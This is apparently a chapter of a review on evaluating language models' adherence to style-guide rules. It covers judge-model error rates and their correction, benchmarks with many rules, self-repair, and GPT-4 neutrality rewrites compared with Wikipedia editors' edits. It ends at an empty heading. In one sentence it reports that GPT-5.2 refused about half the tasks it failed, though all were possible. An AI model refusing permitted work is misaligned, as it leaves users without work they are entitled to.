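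The human score of 0.744 also limits what any judge's score can show, because a judge that disagrees with the official verdict is not always wrong. The models did best on requirements about numbers and format, and worst on style and on fitting a situation, such as a particular audience. They also fell furthest behind people on those last two. A publisher most needs a judge for these rules, since code can check many of the others.

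Wen and colleagues found that answers from stronger models were harder to judge. A judge that worked well on last year's rewrites may therefore miss more violations in this year's, because the remaining faults are less obvious. Taking the majority of five verdicts from GLM-4.6 instead of a single verdict raised the correlation between its ranking of answers and the human ranking only from 0.42 to 0.48, and using more than five brought no further improvement.

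### Violations written on purpose

Marking rewrites by hand takes time, and in a good set most of the marks will be "followed", leaving few violations to test a judge on. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, avoided both problems when they validated a judge for a test of long conversations. They paired 500 requirements with 500 tasks and had Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each write two answers per pair, one meant to satisfy the requirement and one meant to violate it. They took what each answer was meant to do as the correct verdict, which gave them equal numbers of "followed" and "violated", and inspected some of the answers by hand.

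The four candidate judges caught 98.1% to 98.8% of the violations but accepted only 84.9% to 91.1% of the answers meant to comply. By this measure, false alarms were the main problem, whereas in *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o accepted more than half of the failing answers.

A judge model can catch nearly every deliberate violation of a rule and still miss many accidental ones. Much of this difference may arise because deliberate violations are easier to see. A model told to break a rule requiring the active voice can write every sentence in the passive, while a model that breaks it by accident may leave one passive in a subordinate clause. Accidental violations also tend to occur where a rule is easy to overlook, and the judge may overlook it there too.

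Some of the verdicts counted as false alarms may have been correct. A model can easily break a rule on purpose, but it may fail when it tries to follow one. If a judge notices that failure, its verdict is counted as an error unless a person has corrected the label. The choice of requirements also favoured the judges, because Canaverde and colleagues had removed requirements on which three models often disagreed, and those three were among the four candidate judges.

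Deliberate violations are still a useful first test, because a judge that misses them is unlikely to catch subtler ones. But its error rates should be measured on accidental violations.

### How judge errors distort an adherence rate

Suppose a judge misses 30% of violations and raises a false alarm on 5% of compliant texts. If a model follows a rule in 90 of 100 texts, the judge accepts, on average, 85.5 of those 90 and 3 of the 10 violations, so the measured adherence rate is 88.5%. If the model follows the rule in only 60 texts, the judge accepts 57 of them and 12 of the 40 violations, and the measured rate is 69%.

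Let $\theta$ be the true adherence rate, $r$ the reported rate, $m$ the share of violations that the judge misses, and $e$ the share of compliant texts on which it raises a false alarm. Then

$$r=(1-e)\,\theta+m\,(1-\theta).$$

The same judge can make a good model look slightly worse and a poor one much better. The two kinds of error cancel out when $\theta=m/(m+e)$, which is about 86% in this example. The reported rate is too low above that point and too high below it. The judge also shrinks differences between models. The two models' true rates are 30 points apart, but their reported rates differ by only 19.5 points. An editor could wrongly conclude that a revised prompt had made little difference.

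Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta=\frac{r-m}{1-e-m}$$

For the reported 69%, the formula gives $(0.69-0.30)/0.65=0.60$. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models, with $m$ and $e$ estimated from texts that people have also marked.

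The correction rests on several assumptions:

- **The judge does better than guessing.** *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes this condition, which means that $m+e$ must be below 1. The closer the sum is to 1, the more the division magnifies any error in the estimates.
- **The human verdicts are right.** If people disagree about a rule, the formula corrects the judge towards one group's reading of it.
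- **The error rates carry over.** The judge must miss the same share of violations in the scored texts as in the marked ones, and raise false alarms on the same share of compliant texts. The proportion of violations can differ between the two sets. An evaluator may therefore collect extra violations for the marked set, as long as they are typical of those in the scored texts.
- **The two sets of texts are independent.** *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires this for the formula's margin of error.

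The formula can give an impossible corrected rate, such as 103% if this judge reported 97%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the judge's error rates were measured on a different kind of text.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because $m$ and $e$ are themselves estimates. With $n$ judged texts, $n_b$ hand-marked violations and $n_f$ hand-marked compliant texts, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

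$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n_b}+\theta^2\,\dfrac{e(1-e)}{n_f}}{(1-e-m)^2}.$$

Suppose the judge marks 88.5% of 1,000 rewrites as compliant, and people have labeled 50 texts as violations and 50 as compliant. The corrected compliance rate is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way. Judging thousands more rewrites would hardly narrow that margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 compliant texts. Labeling 200 compliant texts instead of 50 would reduce it to between five and six points. For a model that often breaks the rule, labeling more violations helps more. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten texts of each kind and using the results to decide which kind to add.

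### When the judge errs differently on two models

A judge's error rates can differ between models, so reusing rates measured on one model can distort comparisons with another. Suppose models A and B both follow a rule in 80% of texts, but B's violations are subtler. The judge misses 30% of A's violations and 50% of B's, and it wrongly flags 5% of compliant texts from each. It therefore passes 82% of A's texts and 86% of B's. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 80% for A and 86.2% for B, which widens the gap from 4 points to 6.2 even though the models follow the rule equally often.

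Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case like this in real data. The paper measures judge quality as $J=1-e-m$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its $J$ was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models put the weaker one ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded the true result.

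Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, with its interval, before relying on a corrected comparison. If $J$ clearly differs between models, each model needs its own hand-marked texts. If $J$ is low, no correction will make the judge dependable. Another method takes the human pass rate on a random sample of one model's texts, then adds the judge's pass rate on all that model's texts minus its pass rate on the sample. This method gave steadier estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula in Fiedler's simulations, but it always needs hand-marked texts from every model.

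### Validating a judge rule by rule

An overall accuracy figure for a judge can hide a rule on which it fails, just as the overall recall of Boeing's checker hid its weakness on the passive. An evaluator can validate a judge for each rule as follows:

1. Give to code every rule that code can check, including all counts. For each remaining rule, write down the condition, the action and any exceptions.
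2. Collect rewrites from every model in the comparison. Have two people mark each rule as followed, broken or not applicable, without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. A third person settles disagreements. If the two often disagree, narrow the rule before testing the judge.
3. Aim for at least 50 followed and 50 broken cases per rule. If violations are scarce, mark more rewrites. Do not choose extra cases from those the judge has flagged, since that would leave out the violations it misses. Report results on deliberate violations separately.
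4. Give the judge one rule at a time, the rewrite and, where the rule depends on it, the source text. Have it decide first whether the condition holds, and make it quote the words behind each complaint.
5. Adjust the judge's prompt on half of the marked rewrites and measure its errors on the other half, for the reason that Wojcik and colleagues planned to collect a new test set.
6. For each rule and each model, report the shares of missed violations and false alarms with their intervals. Repeat the test when the judge, the guide or the rewriting model changes.

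The invented results below are for a rule that writers must explain a technical term at first use:

| People's verdict | Judge: followed | Judge: broken | Judge: not applicable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 93 | 5 | 2 | 100 |
| Broken | 12 | 33 | 5 | 50 |
| Not applicable | 4 | 1 | 45 | 50 |

The judge missed 17 of the 50 violations, or 34%. In five of those 17, it marked the rule as not applicable. An evaluator who dropped every case marked that way before comparing the verdicts would find only 12 misses in 45 violations, or 27%. The correction formula accepts only two verdicts, so someone has to decide which cases the rule applies to before using it. Here, a person would have to review the 52 rewrites that the judge marked as not applicable, about a quarter of the sample.

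## Obeying many rules at once

A judge that gives the right verdict on every rule still leaves an editor with the question of how many rewrites are free of faults. Suppose 20 rules of a guide apply to a text, and a model follows each of them 95% of the time. If breaking one rule makes it neither more nor less likely that the model breaks another, the all-rules pass rate is

$$P=\prod_{j=1}^{20}A_j=0.95^{20}\approx 0.36.$$

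Rewrites break one rule on average, and 64% break at least one. The model would have to follow each rule 96.6% of the time for half of its rewrites to break none, and 99.7% of the time for 95% of them to break none.

The share of rewrites that follow every rule depends on whether the failures occur together. Suppose a model follows each of 20 rules in 95% of its rewrites. If it breaks all 20 rules in the same 5% of rewrites, the other 95% are clean. If it never breaks two rules in the same rewrite, every rewrite contains exactly one fault.

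Failures are likely to overlap partly, because some drafts are harder than others. Suppose the model follows each of 20 rules 99% of the time on 80 easy drafts and 79% of the time on 20 hard ones. The average is still 95%, but about 66% of the rewrites follow every rule, compared with 36% if failures were independent across all drafts. Conflicting rules, such as a limit on sentence length and a rule to spell out abbreviations, lower the share instead. An evaluator therefore has to count the rewrites that follow every rule directly.

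### From three instructions to 500

IFEval (Zhou et al., 2023) made it common to check instructions with code, but each of its prompts contains only one to three instructions. LiveBench (2024) used such instructions in a task closer to editing, where models had to paraphrase or simplify Guardian articles while following them. IFScale (2025) raised the number of instructions to 500, but every instruction was to include a given word in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of the 500 words.

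Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Code checked them all. The table shows the share of essays that broke no rule:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
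|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The fall is larger than multiplication alone would produce. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably in a list of 40 as in a list of ten, about 77% of its essays would have followed every rule ($0.938^4$), not 24%. The added rules weren't harder either, since Eliav describes the five fixed rules as the hard ones. Either the model overlooked more rules as the list grew, or the rules made each other harder to follow, because every required word had to fit into the same short essay.

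How the prompt presented the rules mattered less than their number. No single format (bulleted list, plain lines, prose or table) was best for all models. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini's share by 8.7.

### Replacing words in a meaningless text

In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) designed a test to separate the two explanations. The model receives a list of rules such as "lake → stone" and a text, and has to replace every "lake" with "stone" and copy everything else exactly. The text consists of random one-syllable nouns in lines of ten, with no punctuation or meaning. A program makes the same replacements, and its output gives the correct word at every position.

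The rules are *atomic*, meaning each replacement is either entirely right or entirely wrong. They are also *independent*, meaning that following one never changes what another requires. No word appears in two rules, and none of the replacement words occurs in the original text, so one rule's output can't trigger another.

Adding ordinary style rules can make each rule harder to follow, whereas adding rules to the word test lengthens the list without making any single replacement harder. Kutomanov cites a result from *When Instructions Multiply* on a rule limiting lines of code to 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% of the time alongside five other code style rules. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 99% to 20%. The other rules also changed what the code had to look like, so these figures can't show how much of the drop came from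 the models' limits and how much from a harder task.

The program compares the answer with the correct version line by line and distinguishes three kinds of failure:

- In the first kind, the model writes a wrong word but keeps the structure of the text.
- In the second, it drops or inserts a word, which spoils the rest of that line but not the next one.
- In the third, it loses its place in the text or stops early, so that the remaining lines no longer match.

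An editor would recognise the three kinds of failure as a wrong term, a damaged sentence and a draft missing its last page. All replacements after a failure of the third kind count as wrong.

### What 37 rules means

GPT-4o mini, the only model tested, answered 2,958 requests containing 642,430 words to replace. Kutomanov estimates that the model can follow about 37 to 38 rules at once with 95% of replacements correct, or 18 to 19 when every word of the text needs replacing. Both figures have a margin of error of about four to six rules and apply to the start of a short text.

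The capacity calculation measures accuracy in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong replacements. Under the lightest load, GPT-4o mini is 13.8 units above the 95% level. The calculation subtracts an amount for each added rule, and the capacity is the largest number of rules for which the total stays within 13.8 units. For 37 rules, it subtracts about 2.2 units for the length of the list and 11 for the rules' positions in it. The capacity is easy to misread as the list length at which accuracy falls to 95%.

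But each replacement is affected only by the position of its own rule, not by the positions of all the others. By the same fitted curves, the last rule in a list of 37 loses only about 2.8 units, which leaves it far above 95%. Kutomanov acknowledges that the capacity is not the number of rules at which an individual replacement drops to 95%. It is an index for comparing models, and so far there is only one model to compare. Staying below 18 rules doesn't guarantee good results either. In one comparison with eight rules, GPT-4o mini got only about half the replacements right when the text consisted entirely of the eight words to be replaced, but nearly all of them right when the text contained 64 different words.

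The separate effects are more useful to someone writing a prompt than the index:

- **Length of the list.** Each doubling of the number of rules cut the odds of a right replacement by about a third.
- **Position in the list.** The first eight rules did about equally well. For rules 65 to 128, the odds were about a third of those for the first rule.
- **Length of the text.** The model lost its place in 995 of the 2,958 requests. Each doubling of the text multiplied the odds of this by about 11, while the number of rules made no difference once text length and the share of words to replace were held constant.

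If the last result holds for real drafts, an editor whose model drops passages should split the draft before shortening the guide.

The test also shows that failures can be linked even when rules are independent by design. Some requests were much harder than others, and the load did not explain the difference. The hard requests lowered the average, so for 95% of all replacements to be right, the model had to get 99.3% right on a request of median difficulty. Because failures cluster in the hard requests, more answers are free of faults than multiplication would predict, as with the 80 easy and 20 hard drafts.

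GPT-4o mini is a small model from July 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced it. Testing it cost about $6 at list prices. Kutomanov estimates that an equally thorough test of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 would cost up to about $9,500, mainly because their answers can be longer and are priced higher.

### Measurements of newer models

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) is the newest comparison across many models. It tested 15 models on writing tasks with 1 to 12 rules each, drawn from 36 kinds of rule that code can check.

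| Model | Answers that followed every rule | Number of rules at which this share first fell below half |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 31.6% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.8% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.4% | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 5 followed all ten of Eliav's rules in 94% of its essays, but the strongest model in Vasileva's test failed more than half the time with seven rules. Much of this difference comes from the rules themselves. Vasileva included some that no publisher imposes, such as writing a sentence that correctly states its own word count. The number of rules a model can follow therefore means little without a description of those rules.

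Adding more rules also reduced compliance with some rules much more than others. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule, and 90% of the time across all the tests. They always wrote the required number of sentences when that was the only rule, but did so only 54% of the time across all the tests. A model can check for a forbidden word whenever it is about to write one, but it has to keep count of sentences throughout the answer. This suggests that models given a long style guide will follow bans on words more reliably than limits on length.

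Some failures had little to do with the rules. GPT-5.2 refused about half of the tasks it failed, although all of them were possible. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its output limit went from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because its reasoning had been using up the space for the answer.

Vasileva also measured the correlation between failures on different rules, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.067, and Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent. The strongest correlations were between rules that depend on the same feature. For example, a model that writes one sentence too many breaks every rule that relies on the number of sentences.

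However, even a weak correlation between rules matters when there are many of them. In the example of 20 rules each followed 95% of the time, suppose every pair has a correlation of 0.067 because some texts are harder than others. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of such variation, about 52% of rewrites would follow all 20 rules, instead of the 36% expected if the rules were independent.

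The low average also depends on how the tasks were built. A program rejected combinations of rules that no answer could satisfy, which removed about 98% of combinations when tasks had 12 rules. The owner of a style guide can't discard awkward combinations this way, so the guide's rules may be more strongly linked than the rules in these tasks.

### Single rules, pairs and positions

*MOSAIC*, the test presented in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, uses rules closer to those a company would set. Each of its 4,000 prompts asks for a marketing email, product review, help page or staff memo and includes one to 20 rules from a list of 21. Each rule appears about equally often in lists of every length and, as far as possible, at every position, so its adherence rate doesn't depend on where it was placed. Newer models have since replaced the seven tested in November 2025, which included Claude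 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Rule | Lowest adherence rate | Highest adherence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use positive language | 99.6% | 100% |
| No sentence over 25 words | 99.6% | 99.95% |
| Avoid given keywords | 75% | 99.9% |
| No unsupported superlatives | 66% | 79% |
| Flesch reading-ease score of 70 to 80 | 42% | 81% |
| Arrange the body in lists with dashes | 7% | 99% |

The near-perfect rates for positive language are weak evidence of obedience. Code scored each response from 0 to 1 on this rule, and 0.5 or higher counted as following it, so a response could pass while partly breaking the rule. Most of the prompts also asked for text that promotes or introduces a product, which a model would probably write in positive language anyway. Many prompts left this rule out, so the researchers could have run the same check on those responses to see how much difference the rule made,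 but they published no such comparison.

For pairs of rules, the researchers counted how often a response followed both and calculated the correlation between following one and following the other. Requiring specific keywords made it harder for nearly all the models to reach the readability target. The correlation was −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral. A company with long product names will have the same problem, because the names worsen the readability score and the writer can't change them.

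The order of the rules had no consistent effect across models. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models did better on rules near the start of the list, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral did better on later ones. To find out whether a rule's position matters for a particular model, an editor has to shuffle the list and test that model.

### Repairing a draft

If a model can't follow all the rules in one attempt, it may be able to fix its own draft. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tested this on 538 questions with up to ten instructions each. In the simplest method, a judge model lists the instructions that the draft violates, and the original model then rewrites the draft to follow them, changing as little else as possible. A method that takes more compute skips the list, produces five rewrites and keeps the one that the judge scores highest.

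With ten instructions, Llama 3.3 70B followed 66% of them in its first drafts. This rose to 70% when the judge chose the best of five rewrites, and to 75% when a program chose instead. The judge was right only 73% of the time, and its mistakes lost about half of the possible gain. A publisher that already has program checks for some of its rules should therefore use them to guide the rewrites. Telling the model why it had violated each instruction slightly reduced the gain.

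Repair has also helped newer models only modestly. When Vasileva asked three models to check and revise their answers, the share that followed every rule rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus. In a separate experiment with three other models, five fresh attempts at each task brought only about two fifths of the improvement expected from independent attempts, because the models kept failing in the same way. Asking a model to plan before writing didn't consistently help.

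A repair can also break a rule that the draft followed, as SECC's convergence test showed, so every check has to run again afterwards.

### Measuring conflict between rules

Elder and colleagues suspected that models do worse with more instructions partly because the instructions conflict. They distinguish hard conflicts, where no text can satisfy both instructions, from soft conflicts, where satisfying both is possible but difficult. For example, requiring at least 300 words while banning any repeated word creates a soft conflict. To measure soft conflict, they gave the model two instructions at a time and recorded how often it failed at least one. The conflict score of a set of instructions is the sum of these failures over all ordered pairs, divided by the number of instructions.

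The score rose steeply as sets grew, which Elder and colleagues took as a sign that conflict explains part of the decline. But in a set of $k$ instructions, each one belongs to $k-1$ pairs, so the score grows with the size of the set even if the pairs are no harder. Dividing by $k-1$ removes this effect:

| Instructions | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conflict score | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
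| Score divided by $k-1$ | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The typical pair was no harder in a set of ten than in a set of two, and may not have conflicted at all. Llama 3.3 70B followed 88% of instructions when given two. At that rate, the model would fail at least one of two unrelated instructions 23% of the time ($1-0.88^2$). The score is still somewhat useful as a warning, since sets with higher scores had lower adherence, but it doesn't show whether two rules clash or one rule is hard on its own.

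An editor can separate the two by also testing each rule alone. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the adherence rates of two rules when each is the only one, and $p_{ij}$ is the share of rewrites that follow both when the model has both, then

$$d_{ij}=p_i\,p_j-p_{ij}$$

is the loss from combining them. Suppose a model keeps sentences under 20 words 95% of the time and spells out abbreviations 90% of the time. Without any conflict, it should manage both in about 86% of rewrites. If it manages both in only 70%, the pair costs 16 points, and the guide's owner might exempt sentences that introduce an abbreviation from the word limit.

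### From word replacement to a style guide

A style guide's list of banned terms and their replacements is the part that most resembles the word-replacement test. The list in Simplified Technical English is far longer than the 128 rules that the fitted curves cover. The model also has to interpret the text to apply the list, for example to tell the verb "test" from the noun, whereas in the word-replacement test "lake" always becomes "stone".

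Most other style rules are less like those in the word test, where each rule specifies the exact word to change and each word falls under at most one rule. A real guide should be harder to follow, because the model has to decide whether each rule applies and fixing one fault can affect others. For example, a single sentence in a real draft may be too long, passive and full of unexplained abbreviations, and splitting it may remove one of the other faults or add a new one.

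Following a style guide should be easier than the word test in other ways. Every rule in the word test applies to the text, while many rules in a guide don't apply to a given draft. A model has also seen edited prose in training and may prefer "use" to "utilise" without being told, but nothing has prepared it to replace "lake" with "stone". It can also keep its place more easily in a meaningful text than in a random list of nouns. Some differences between the two tasks make following a guide harder and others make it easier, and nobody has measured their size, so 37 rules can't serve as a maximum length for a style guide.

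An editor can measure the effect of length on the guide itself. The method is to pick one rule and a set of drafts to which it applies, and have the model rewrite them under four conditions:

1. The prompt contains only the chosen rule.
2. It also contains 30 rules that don't apply to any of the drafts.
3. It contains 30 rules that do apply but concern other features of the text.
4. It contains 30 rules that apply and affect the same sentences.

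Suppose adherence is 98% in the first condition, 96% in the second, 93% in the third and 80% in the fourth. The length of the list then lowers adherence by two percentage points, having more work to do lowers it by three, and overlap between rules lowers it by 13. Dropping irrelevant rules from the prompt could recover only the two points lost to the list's length. To recover the rest, the editor would have to apply the overlapping rules in separate passes or rewrite them so that they no longer interfere. If most of the loss came in the second condition instead, it would be better to select the rules that apply to each draft.

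## Comparing model rewrites with encyclopedia editors' own edits

Most tests with long lists of rules use rules that code can check, but applying Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy takes judgement. Wikipedia keeps a public record of how its volunteer editors have applied the policy, so researchers can give a model a sentence that an editor once corrected and compare the two corrections. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with models available in early 2024. The study first appeared that year, and newer models have since replaced all the ones it tested, so its scores are out of date. Researchers running any test of this kind still have to decide how to treat changes that the model made and the editor did not.

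### Recognising a biased sentence

The sentences came from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus. Its creators started from 423,823 revisions made between 2004 and 2019, kept those that editors had justified by the neutrality policy, and paired each original sentence with its corrected version. The corpus covers biased wording, such as praise or stereotypes, which an editor can fix without looking anything up. It doesn't cover other parts of the policy, such as giving opposing views their due weight.

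In the first test, GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral Medium labelled 300 sentences as biased or neutral. Half came from before an editor's correction and half from after, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers tried three definitions of neutrality, each with and without ten examples from the same subject area. Average accuracy was 58%, and the best combination, GPT-4 with the policy's principles and no examples, reached 63%. A later prompt with 20 worked examples reached 64%, but on only 90 sentences, so the margin of error is about ten points.

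Stating the policy's principles in the prompt made little difference. Without examples, GPT-4 scored 59% without the principles and 63% with them, a gap that could be due to chance. However, even the prompt without the principles mentioned "the NPOV policy", which the models had probably read in training.

Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 classified 83% of the sentences as biased, while Mistral Medium classified too many as neutral. All three models tended to flag sentences because of single loaded words. For example, GPT-4 flagged a sentence that clearly attributed the description of Obama as a "hypocrite" to an advertisement. GPT-4 misjudged when the rule applies, since the policy forbids Wikipedia to state opinions as facts but allows it to report them.

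Some of the errors may be in the labels. One sentence marked as biased says that people "can see far over the great plains of illinois" on a clear day, and a reader without the rest of the article could hardly guess what the editor objected to. A sentence is marked as neutral once an editor has finished correcting it, but it may still contain bias.

### Scoring a rewrite against an editor's

In the second test, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased sentences, and the researchers compared the words it removed with those the editor had removed. They ignored punctuation and common words such as "the". If $A$ is the set of words that the model removed and $B$ the set that the editor removed, then

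$$\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|B|}.$$

These are the same fractions as for Boeing's checker, with the editor's deletions standing in for the true violations. An invented sentence shows how they work:

| Version | Sentence | Words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Sadly, the visionary mayor shut the town's beloved and historic theatre in 1994. | |
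| Editor | The mayor shut the town's historic theatre in 1994. | sadly, visionary, beloved |
| Model | The mayor closed the town's beloved theatre in 1994 because of financial difficulties. | sadly, visionary, shut, historic |

The model removed two of the three words the editor removed, so its recall is 67%. Two of the model's four removals match the editor's, so its precision is 50%. Precision counts the model's two extra removals equally, although replacing "shut" with "closed" is a matter of taste and some editors would call "historic" a word of praise.

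Neither fraction counts the words that a model adds, so making up the financial difficulties doesn't lower the model's score on either one. The model could also have replaced "visionary" with "far-sighted" and still received credit for removing the word. Recall measures whether the model removed the words that the editor objected to, not whether it fixed the sentence, so deleting the whole sentence would give a recall of 100%.

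### What GPT-4 changed

The researchers gave GPT-4 four prompts: a direct prompt and a critique prompt, each with and without an extra instruction to change as few words as possible. The direct prompt listed the principles and asked for a neutral version with minimal changes. The critique prompt asked the model to explain how the sentence broke the policy before rewriting it. The word counts below are calculated from the researchers' published statistics and exclude common words.

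| Prompt | Recall | Precision | Words removed | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, extra instruction | 67% | 47% | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Direct | 77% | 37% | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Critique, extra instruction | 82% | 36% | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Critique | 89% | 29% | 8.4 | 17.5 |
| **Average of the four** | 79% | 37% | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| **Wikipedia editors** | | | 2.4 | 1.4 |

On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. This second figure, its precision, is slightly too low because the editors had removed no words that counted in 12 of the sentences, so the model scored zero on those whatever it did. Without them, average precision would be about 40%.

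Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that editors neutralise text mainly by removing words, while models do so mainly by adding them. But GPT-4 added more words than it removed only when the prompt had it write a critique first, and most of the difference comes from the critique prompt without the extra instruction. Including that instruction cut the additions from 17.5 words to 6.8. Even with the most restrained prompt, GPT-4 changed about six words per sentence, compared with the editors' four, and missed a third of the words the editors had removed.

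### Which version readers preferred

The researchers then showed 147 crowdworkers in the United States pairs of rewrites, one by an editor and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. All of GPT-4's rewrites came from prompts with the extra instruction. Participants judged GPT-4's rewrite more neutral in 70% of comparisons and more fluent in 61%.

Fluency may have influenced the judgements of neutrality, since GPT-4 often corrected grammar that the editors had left alone. Against this, participants preferred the direct prompt's rewrites for fluency 65% of the time and the critique prompt's only 57%, yet the two did about equally well on neutrality (70% and 69%). The forced choice doesn't explain the preference, because in a small follow-up that allowed the answer "no substantial difference", participants still chose the model's version two to four times as often as the editor's.

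The participants were not Wikipedia editors, and they typically answered two of three practice questions correctly. Their choices show which wording sounds neutral to the public, and experienced editors might choose differently.

### Errors or a fuller application of the policy

The changes that only the model made could be *side effects*, meaning changes that no rule asked for, or they could repair faults that the editor overlooked or didn't bother with. The published examples include candidates for both:

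| Source text | Editor | GPT-4 | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unfortunately", a language is "rarely used" in Java because people think it out of date | Removed "Unfortunately" | Also changed "rarely" to "less commonly" and dropped the reason | Changed the meaning |
| "the noted photographer Mathew Brady" | Removed "noted" | Called Brady "widely recognized for his contributions to photography" | Replaced one violation with another |
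| A wrestler's "gimmick" | Left the word | Changed it to "persona" | Repaired a judgemental word, or lost wrestling's usual term for a character |
| A clinic "can treat" many conditions with herbal medicine and other methods | Changed it to "treats" | Changed it to "claims to treat" | Disputed |

Ashkinaze and colleagues think the model applied the policy more faithfully in the clinic example, because "treats" presents the clinic's promise as a fact. But the principles in the model's prompt also ruled out wording that suggests how believable a statement is, and "claims" suggests doubt, so two editors could cite the same policy and reach opposite conclusions.

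Several findings support the view that the extra changes are errors. GPT-4 made them even when prompted to change as little as possible. Two members of the research team checked 48 rewrites and found unnecessary additions in 14 and unnecessary removals in three. Most of the additions were hedges, such as a reminder to consult a computer's documentation, and none was an invented fact. The crowdworkers' preference and the word "gimmick" support the other view, but more weakly, because the crowdworkers judged whole sentences and could have liked a rewrite despite its extra changes.

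Many of the changes fit neither view because they only altered grammar or style. The researchers did not count the changes in each group, so a precision of 37% can't show how many were mistakes. To find out, several experienced editors would need to sort a random sample of the extra changes without knowing that a model had made them.

Even harmless rewording makes harmful changes harder to spot. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), researchers planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, for example in how often something happens, and four judge models decided whether to approve each passage. When the planted change was the only rewording, the judges wrongly approved between 0% and 45% of the cases. When another model had also rephrased every other sentence, they wrongly approved between 23% and 79%. Telling the judges to check details such as frequency, negation and cause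 reduced this to between 0% and 24%. In a heavily reworded article, a reviewer could miss a fault like the change from "rarely" to "less commonly".

### What one editor's version can settle

An editor's correction shows that one person saw a fault in certain words and found one repair acceptable. It does not show that the remaining words are neutral or that other repairs are wrong. If an article calls a plan "visionary", an editor can delete the word or attribute it to a newspaper already named in the text. Both edits comply with the policy, but they have few changes in common.

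Corrections by several editors would make a better reference. A model that keeps a word has probably missed a fault if all the editors removed it, but not necessarily if only one did. However, the editors' agreement is likely to be limited. In a 2013 study, people asked to pick out the one word that a Wikipedia editor had found biased were right only 37% of the time.

Rewrites can also come to resemble the editors' versions much more closely without becoming noticeably more neutral, so a test that scores only resemblance can overstate the improvement. In *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini neutralised sentences from an extended version of the same corpus. Adding the policy and five examples to a simple prompt raised the overlap with the editors' wording from 0.34 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the share of rewrites that a trained classifier labelled neutral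 rose only from 90% to 91%.

According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), classifiers trained on editors' revisions are suitable for judging the tone of Wikipedia articles, but may respond to differences in style when applied to text from elsewhere. A model's rewrite may differ in style from editors' prose, so the classifier may respond to that difference too.

When Sun, Xu and Li tested TAG on the same policy, they used a judge model instead of comparing rewrites with an editor's wording. This works only if the judge can recognise neutrality, and a judge may have its own leanings, as ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral Medium did. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compares Wikipedia with an AI-written encyclopedia, using several judge models and a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy. The researchers chose the judges partly for their ideological diversity,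 to reduce the risk that the results would reflect political leanings shared by most leading models. When they reworded the prompt, 86% of the ratings did not change, so the ratings are fairly stable, but a judge can still apply the same mistaken idea of neutrality every time.

### How encyclopedia editors have responded

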